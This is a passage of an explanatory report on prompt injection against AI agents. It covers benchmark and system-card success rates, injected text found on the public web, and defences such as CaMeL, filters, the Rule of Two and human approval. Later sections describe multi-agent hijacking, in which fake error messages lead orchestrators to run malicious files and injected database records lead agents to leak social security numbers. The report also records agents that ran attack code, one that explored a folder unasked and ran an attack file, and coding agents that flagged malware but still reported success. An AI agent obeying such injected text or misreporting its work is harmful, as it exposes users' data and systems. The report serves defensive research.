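Directly measured success rates also fall below the formula's predictions. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in another Gray Swan benchmark, which used very strong attacks. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap at 100 attempts would be expected if some scenarios were nearly impossible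 to break.

The formula's estimate can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance on later attempts. In the competition, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate against every model, including the more resistant ones. But participants faced no penalty for failed attempts, whereas someone who sends a company 100 hostile emails gives its staff and filters 100 chances to detect the attack.

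### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's cards include injection results for several settings and different numbers of attempts. The table uses figures from these cards as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and TechFeed.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
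| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.5% | TechFeed |
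| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 15 | 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 15 | 2.0% | TechFeed |

In tests that covered two models, injections succeeded less often against the newer one. In coding tests, they succeeded a fifth as often against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one model under two names) as against Opus 4.8. When attackers had 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was less than half the rate against the older model.

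Comparisons across different tests are much less reliable. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding, but the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%. The newer model may have been worse, or the attacks may have improved, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone. For the same reason, the drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 does not measure a year's progress. TechFeed explains that Anthropic, Gray Swan and the two government institutes developed the newer benchmark to replace one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score.

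After the competition, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so that the lab could make its models more robust. This is a sensible use of the data, but similar attacks are then a less independent test of the lab's later models.

In July 2026, Opus 5 also scored 0% in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's headline about the result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than the evidence. The same model still failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, and 129 scenarios cover only some of the situations a browser agent might face. A model's score also doesn't measure flaws elsewhere in the product, such as the forged click in Claude for Chrome. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

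Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests of misuse, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Better resistance to injection therefore does not guarantee that an agent will be better at refusing harmful requests made directly by its users. Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

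Comparing developers fairly requires testing every model with the same attacks and scoring, which separate system cards don't do. Gray Swan's tests come closer. In the benchmark that put Opus 4.5 at 4.7% for one attempt, The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for models including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably makes Gemini 3 Pro look more robust than it is, because it wasn't in the competition and none of the attacks had been developed against it. All of these figures are for models from 2025, so they can't be used to rank the three companies' current ones.

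### Injected text on the public web

Studies of injection outside the laboratory mostly count injected text on web pages, which is much easier to find than victims. These counts don't show how often attacks succeed, because agents may never have read the text or may have ignored it.

Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages each month. It first looked for phrases common in known injections, then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, and finally had people review the results. Searching for phrases alone would not have been enough, because most matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on the subject with a note telling AI agents not to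 follow the commands it quotes.

Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions that would change an assistant's tone, and others wanted to influence how AI tools summarised their pages or to promote their business. One tried to trap agents on a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the user's machine. It judged most of these to be crude experiments or pranks, and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

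Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the underlying counts, so the absolute increase might be small. Its search for well-known phrases is also better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones, and would probably have missed the EchoLeak email. The archive leaves out private email and most social media. Google's finding that the attacks were unsophisticated may therefore partly reflect where and how it looked.

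Unit 42 used its own monitoring data and described 12 cases in detail. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Destroying data came next, at 14.2%. Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5% in the article's text but 5.5% in its chart. Attempts at unauthorised payments made up 6.2%. The article does not give the total number of cases behind these percentages.

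The team rated severity by what the text asked for, because it had little evidence about which attacks worked. It rated a hidden instruction to delete an agent's database as critical, even if no agent with a database ever visits the page. Its low-severity examples include a web developer's hidden request to repeat one word five million times.

One of the cases looks like a serious criminal attempt. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways and meant to get the ad past AI systems that review advertisements. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled such a system in actual use.

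Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection, while Google emphasises experiments and pranks. The two teams found similar kinds of text and disagree largely about how to describe it. Both have a commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells protection against these attacks, and Google sells the AI products they target.

Other security vendors have found more signs of criminal intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injected texts that Forcepoint found on the web, some of which aimed to commit fraud or steal access keys.

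The two campaigns that Zscaler documented, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, look more organised. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, which someone hiding a joke on a personal blog would have no reason to do. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. These tools are evidence of demand, but they do not show how many attacks have succeeded.

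Confirmed harm is much harder to find in these studies. The fraudulent payments that the OECD recorded are one reported example, but neither Google nor Unit 42 identifies a victim in its study of the web. Victims may not always know they were attacked, since thousands of attacks in the competition left no obvious sign in the agent's reply. The lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it also doesn't show how many attacks went undetected.

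## Defences against injection and what they cost

Developers have three main ways to defend an agent. They can train the model to give less weight to text from tools, put a filter in front of it to catch injected text, or restrict what the agent can do regardless of what it has read. Training and filters are meant to stop the model from following injected text. Restrictions limit the damage if it does, but they tend to reduce the agent's usefulness more than the other two defences, because blocking harmful actions usually blocks some useful ones too.

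### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to resist injection with example prompts in which text from a low-ranking source, such as a tool result, conflicts with the user's request. Training rewards responses that follow the user. This defence adds no separate component to check for attacks once the agent is in use. The model still reads the whole prompt, but it is less likely to act on injected text.

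Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to injection with little loss in its ability to complete tasks. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports tests of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised the share of users' tasks the model completed while under attack from 25% to 32%. A further round of training cut attack success to zero, but task completion fell to 28%. Training may also explain much of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Gray Swan competition.

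However, a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones, and the training can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. They had it act as an email assistant and asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. Some emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The original Llama replied to 54% of these, and SecAlign to 88%. SecAlign also replied more often to emails without this claim.

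On 4,300 older injections written by people, the same model never sent an email it shouldn't have, but neither did the original Llama. When asked to report suspicious content to the user, the original Llama flagged 90% of the injections, compared with 55% for SecAlign. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught SecAlign to suppress its response to familiar attack patterns. These results are for one open model, so they don't show that all such training has this effect.

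### Filters

A filter scores how much a piece of text, such as an email, resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the harness blocks the text or removes the suspicious part. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. Companies like filters because they can add one without changing the model.

Most filters receive the email but not the user's request, so they can't tell whether the user wanted the agent to do what the email asks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. The two versions scored a randomly chosen hostile email above a randomly chosen neutral one 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately left out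 the phrases that filters learn to spot, so these results are weak evidence of how well Prompt Guard catches crude injections, which were most of what Google found on the public web.

Filters that look for commands are also likely to miss forged data, such as the false email address that an agent saved in its memory. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found serious flaws of this kind in products including Claude in Chrome, Claude Code and Codex. Training a model to rank instructions probably wouldn't help much either, because the agent is still trying to do what the user asked.

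### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading this can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the attacks were automated, with a program that tried an attack and used the result to improve the next attempt. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

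Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Meta SecAlign reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Data Sentinel reported missing almost no injections. In the team's own tests with fixed attacks, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%.

| Defence | What it does | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
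| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks only) | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks only) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
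| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

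People were still better attackers than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke all of them.

The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences. The tests also used a powerful attacker. The automated attacks had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, access to the confidence score for each attempt, which a stranger emailing a company would not have. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a security test should measure the defence and not the attacker's resources. They still think filters are worth having, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

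Later work with a weaker attacker reached a similar result. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only whether an attempt worked. Five defences almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also held up against the automated attacker. PIGuard, for example, blocked all of the fixed attacks, but the automated attacker got through 28% of the time.

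Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to take whatever action the content called for, such as doing what an email says. None of the 12 defences in the earlier study restricts what an agent is allowed to do, so its results do not show how well such restrictions work. Five of the researchers who wrote that study had helped to design a defence that does restrict the agent, called CaMeL.

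### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that sets the agent's actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example much like a user asking the inbox assistant to find Dana's address in the latest email and send her a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

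A planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the latest email, extract the address, and send the reminder to that address. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. To extract the address, it hands the email to another model, which has no tools and can only return an address. Injected text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email.

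The email could still cause the second model to return the wrong address. Willison's earlier two-model design had this gap. CaMeL closes it by labelling every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted, and the label carries over to anything the program derives from it. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule. The reminder goes out if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise the assistant asks the user.

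This is the closest agents have come to a parameterised query, since the untrusted text can fill in a value but can't change the command. The system doesn't have to recognise an injection. This protects the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that what it reports is true. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that an injection can still alter the value the second model returns, so a summary of a hostile email could be wrong.

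### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks, but when there was no attack it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The team had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same five models with and without CaMeL, which isolates its effect better. (One of the researchers also helped to design CaMeL.) They tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test could not show whether CaMeL made it safer, though stronger attacks might have.

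On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to be better at planning everything in advance, so the loss may keep shrinking.

Part of the burden is extra preparation. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules about who may receive what. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says even he finds such policies hard to think through.

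Other tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Dana's email requests, the planning model can't list the steps, because they are in the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on requests of this kind, and CaMeL protects users from those attacks largely because it can't do the task.

### Successors to CaMeL

Agents that operate a screen are especially hard to plan for, because the right click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could watch the screen freely.

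Injected text could not add actions to these plans, but misleading images or page elements could make the agent take the wrong branch, such as one that led to a malicious site. Labels help less in this setting because a mouse click might do anything from logging in to deleting a file. A rule about sending email is easy to write because the tool always does the same thing.

Labels also spread. If an agent reads one untrusted sentence and the system then labels all its later output untrusted, the rules soon block ordinary work. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. In its test, a rule that blocked untrusted calls still stopped all 34 attacks. But the method kept the labels on almost all, but not all, of the inputs involved in attacks, so it gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

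*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an older solution, which is to allow specific exceptions, such as releasing one piece of private data or treating one untrusted document as trusted for a single purpose. Somebody has to approve these exceptions. Prudentia, a planner introduced in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), accounts for the rules while planning so that it needs fewer approvals. It completed more tasks than earlier systems that enforced the same rules without planning around them.

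The November survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also covers systems that extend the idea to longer and larger jobs. GAAP records what an agent has disclosed across tasks, which could help against attacks spread over several sessions. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed Multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data separate when one agent passes work to another.

### The Rule of Two

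Most companies don't run anything like CaMeL, but they can still choose which abilities to combine in one agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

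The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. It therefore covers the assistant that could delete password-reset emails but couldn't send anything.

Meta gives examples of what a developer might give up. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's personal details, so it must ask the user before booking or paying for anything. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but runs in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to internal systems reads only material from trusted authors.

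An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. It might search the open web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. This prevents data theft, but text from the web is still in the prompt and could distort the agent's answer. Meta says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in a response. Like the trifecta, the rule can miss attacks spread across sessions, unless the developer counts saved notes as untrustworthy input.

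### What human approval adds

A person can supply knowledge of what the user wants, which the agent often lacks. If an email says that the user agreed to a refund last week, the user knows whether that's true. Human approval also works for actions that no rule anticipated. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. Approval can settle this for one action at a time.

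User approval works only if the user sees the whole action and can judge it. The approval box in the WhatsApp demonstration didn't show the whole action. A user may also have no way to check a claim about somebody else, such as a supplier's new bank details, and could be misled by the same email that misled the agent.

People also get tired, and a user who approves dozens of harmless requests a day is likely to approve a harmful one. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged in March 2025. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval doesn't suit agents that run in the background. Approval is therefore most useful when it is rare, so it makes sense to combine it with rules that let the software decide routine cases.

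The harness also has to enforce the approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested assistants on email threads that mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases. When the user had explicitly said that external emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for two other models. A harness that refused to send external emails without approval would have stopped the remaining 12% as well.

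### Two arguments that injection can't be fully prevented

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data can't solve prompt injection, because whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts the agent can't check. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should go ahead if the head really did approve the refund, but otherwise the email is an attack.

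Suppose the agent sees exactly the same thing whether the claim is true or false. It must then act with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly acts on a false claim with probability p, and wrongly refuses a true one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Better training can't change this, because the agent has no information to distinguish the two cases.

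The proof assumes that such a pair of cases exists and that the attacker can produce the false one, but it does not show that this is true of every agent. If the agent could check the approval in the company's records, it could tell the two cases apart and the result would not apply. The researchers acknowledge this, but they expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently.

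They also tested an attacking model that repeatedly rewrote emails to persuade an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that the user had not authorised. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. This shows that false context can be very effective. But the assistant had instructions to act without asking the user, which removed the most obvious way to check a claim.

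Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove something narrower. Their theorem concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold. The theorem says that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
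- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

To see why, imagine a series of prompts that changes gradually from safe to dangerous. At some point the score reaches the threshold exactly. The wrapper leaves the safe prompts just before that point unchanged, so if it is continuous, it must leave this one unchanged too. This prompt's score therefore stays at the threshold instead of falling below it, so the wrapper is not complete.

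The proof is correct and computer-checked, but it assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps and that the danger score varies smoothly. It guarantees only that a prompt exactly at the threshold gets through, and that prompt might be harmless. A stronger version proves that some clearly dangerous prompts get through, but it also assumes that the danger score rises steeply enough near the threshold.

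Real prompts consist of separate tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues add a version of their result for finite sets. In this version, a wrapper that preserves utility and makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a failure, since a filter that deletes an injection from an email should leave the same text as if the injection had never been there.

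The theorem doesn't apply to filters that block a prompt outright, as many do. The paper also excludes training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on the model's output and human review. Its title is about why defences against prompt injection fail, but the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly failed simply because they didn't recognise the attacks.

### Limiting harm when an injection succeeds

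Both arguments concern whether a system can always tell an attack from a legitimate request. Neither shows that a successful injection has to do much damage. A company can accept that its system can't always tell the difference, and restrict what the agent can do so that a successful attacker gains little.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested this directly with ELBA, a system that makes an agent write each action as a program and rejects any program that would break the rules. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read something and then decide what to do next, but the agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text, as David C recommended. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their rules.

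To test the worst case, the researchers then replaced a sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection, so that it had nothing else to follow. They ran 735 tests on each of four models. Without the rules, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with the rules. The improvement cannot have come from the models recognising injections better, because the test gave them no chance to do so.

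Under attack, the agents completed between 40% and 48% of users' tasks with the rules on, compared with 67% to 76% without them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object to strict isolation because an agent that ignores every outside claim will also ignore a genuine approval. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses the work of 11 researchers who consider the loss of usefulness worthwhile and recommend building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks.

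The protection also depends on how good the rules are. Zhou and colleagues guarantee that an agent won't break its policy, but the policy may allow something harmful. If a payments agent can pay any new supplier up to £500 without approval, a fake invoice for £400 breaks no rule. The limit keeps each loss small, but the company would need another limit on the total to stop an attacker from getting a hundred such invoices paid.

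## Hijacking the coordination of agents within one system

Developers can also divide a job among several agents to limit what each can do. For example, one agent reads web pages but can't run programs, while a separate agent runs programs and never opens web pages. The agents report to one another, and an orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent acts next. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker manipulates that decision. Text on a web page can then cause a program to run on the user's computer, even though the agent that read the page can't run programs.

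### How an orchestrator uses reports

Microsoft's *Magentic-One*, first released in November 2024, describes a common arrangement. An orchestrator directs four other agents: one browses the web, one reads local files, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator makes a plan, gives an agent a subtask, reads the agent's report and notes whether the work has moved forward. It then chooses the next agent. If several steps bring no progress, it can write a new plan.

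This flexibility makes such systems useful. If a user wants a chart of figures that a website offers only as a compressed file, the orchestrator can have the code runner unpack the file, although no programmer planned for that step. Microsoft warns that web pages may be able to inject prompts into the system, and recommends running it in an isolated container with limited access to data.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish two kinds of information that agents exchange, the content the user asked for (such as the text of a file) and metadata (such as error messages and progress reports). The orchestrator relies on metadata to choose the next step, but both kinds reach it as text, so a file can contain a sentence that looks like an error message.

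### A false error message

In their simplest attack, the user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment. The orchestrator passes the request to the file reader. The file contains a malicious program and a fake error message stating that the file must be run before it can be read. The file reader reports the message accurately. The orchestrator mistakes it for a real error and tells the code runner to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

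Each agent does roughly what its developers intended. The file reader returns the file's contents, and the orchestrator looks for a way around errors. The code runner receives an instruction from its own orchestrator, with no sign that an attacker suggested it. Triedman and colleagues compare the agents to Hardy's confused deputy because they pass on the attacker's request as if it were their own finding.

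This is why the attack can work even when no single agent would obey the injected text directly. A file reader that never follows injected instructions will still report what the file contains, and a code runner trained to refuse instructions from untrusted sources still takes them from the orchestrator. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent requested it.

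Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, which they define as an attack on a single agent's reasoning. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* calls the hijacking a variant of prompt injection. That seems the better description, since the orchestrator still follows the attacker's text, even though it receives that text from another agent.

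### Success rates in 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four then-recent models. In the main test, the user asked about a web page that sent the system to a second file containing the attack. Averaged across models, the malicious program ran in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. The table gives the rate for each combination over 60 runs.

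| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The GPT-4o results are the best evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe system. When the user asked directly for the same kind of malicious program, systems using GPT-4o never ran it, and they refused outright 72% of the time. The Gemini results are weaker evidence because systems using those models complied with the direct request in about 40% of attempts.

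Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order, so the attacker can't influence which agent runs next, yet the attack worked at least as well there. This is probably because the code runner always gets a turn and can see part of what the other agents have written. A fixed order therefore helps only if it leaves out agents that the task doesn't need.

The team also tested other versions of the attack. Using AutoGen, they put the false error and the program on a single page, which lowered the success rate to between 0% and 37%. A screenshot of the attack text worked in up to 65% of attempts with one combination of model and orchestrator. On CrewAI, a version that collected personal data and sent it to the attacker needed more steps, so it had more chances to fail. It succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts.

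Three older injection templates almost never worked on these systems, and the researchers conclude that hijacking exploits a new weakness. The comparison is a little unfair because they designed the false errors for multi-agent systems but took the templates from earlier work. An injection written for the same systems might have done better. The researchers also measured these rates on models that are now several generations old, so the rates don't predict how often the attack would work today.

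The records of individual runs may remain useful evidence for longer than the rates, because they show how one agent's refusal can fail to stop an attack. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the program run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file reader wrote some instead, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code runner executed it. One system finished a harmless task, then explored the folder without being asked, found an attack file and ran it.

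### When the reader is hijacked too

In the false-error attack, the first agent only has to report accurately, but *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the first agent also obeys the injected text. The system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends emails. The database held public employee records and a private table of social security numbers, which the database agent could open only for authorised users.

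The attacker has no such authorisation but can add text to a public record. Later, an authorised user asks an ordinary question, such as which department somebody works in. The database agent reads the injected text, fetches the private numbers and returns them with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes this request to the email agent. The access control works as designed, because the agents use the authorised user's permissions.

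Four of the five models tested leaked data at least once. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1-mini leaked once in every seven to nine questions, and GPT-4.1 once in every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers. But in a version of the test without the email agent, where the attack asked the system to copy the numbers into the public table, Claude Sonnet 4 copied them once in every 78 to 500 questions.

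The researchers then combined the two extremes, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents. This system leaked once in every six to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the injected text in a way that hid its purpose, so the text that reached the stronger model no longer looked suspicious. Companies that use cheap models for reading and their best model for decisions may therefore get little protection from the better model. Asking agents to summarise what they read instead of quoting it is not a safeguard either.

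Trail of Bits built several demonstrations with Google's agent development kit but did not measure success rates. In one, a web page made the web reader save a false user preference that any code it found should be passed to the code runner. The attack took effect only when the user later asked about a different page. Another used a loop in which the code runner could create web pages, and the web reader could read them and call the code runner again. A third got past a security check that examined only web content, because the injected text was in the page's address.

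### Evidence against a bad report

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second opinion protects an orchestrator when one agent gives dangerous advice, since another agent can contradict it and the orchestrator can compare the two. The tests covered 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, including one running GPT-5.6 Sol. In each task, the orchestrator could consult four subagents, one with a harmful goal and three that served the user.

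On average across the 16 systems, the orchestrator acted on the harmful response in 72% of cases where another subagent contradicted the harmful one. When it had to consult all four subagents, at least one safer response was available in 84% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25%. Swapping the labels that identified which subagents came from the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often it obtained the harmful response.

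The 72% covers only cases in which a contradiction arose, so it is not a rate of harm, and it tended to be highest in the systems that did the least damage overall. Another language model judged the runs, although it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect that adding a checking agent will be enough. Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three remedies the researchers tried, and checking before acting helped only when the harness passed enough evidence back to the orchestrator.

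### Checking whether a step is related to the task

Several defences use a separate model to review messages between agents. Before the orchestrator calls an agent, this model checks whether the call is related to the user's request and likely to further it. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) examined such defences, including LlamaFirewall, and showed that an attacker can get a harmful step past this kind of check even when an advanced model performs it.

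"Related" is a weak test because it checks what a step is about, not where it came from. If a user asks to see a file and a fake error leads the orchestrator to try to run the file first, that step is related to the request. It would even further the request if the error were real, and the reviewer may have too little information to detect that the error is fake. Jha and colleagues blame both the loose definition of an acceptable step and the reviewer's incomplete information.

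They also argue that the safety and the usefulness of a multi-agent system fundamentally conflict. An orchestrator that adapts its plan to every report can recover from a broken link and finish more tasks, but an attacker can change its plan by writing a report. It would be hard to hijack if it never changed its plan because of a report, but then it couldn't recover from the broken link. A stricter reviewer makes the system safer at the expense of some of its usefulness.

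Their own defence, ControlValve, generates a graph of which agent calls can follow which and blocks any call outside it. For a request to summarise a web page, the graph might allow the orchestrator to call the web reader and then answer the user, but not to call the code runner. A false error could still mislead the orchestrator into trying to call the code runner, but ControlValve would block the call.

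Some tasks need the code runner after the web reader, so their graph must include that path. ControlValve therefore adds rules about the circumstances of each call, which it generates without worked examples. Protection in these tasks again depends on the quality of the rules, so a graph is most useful when the task doesn't need the dangerous agent.
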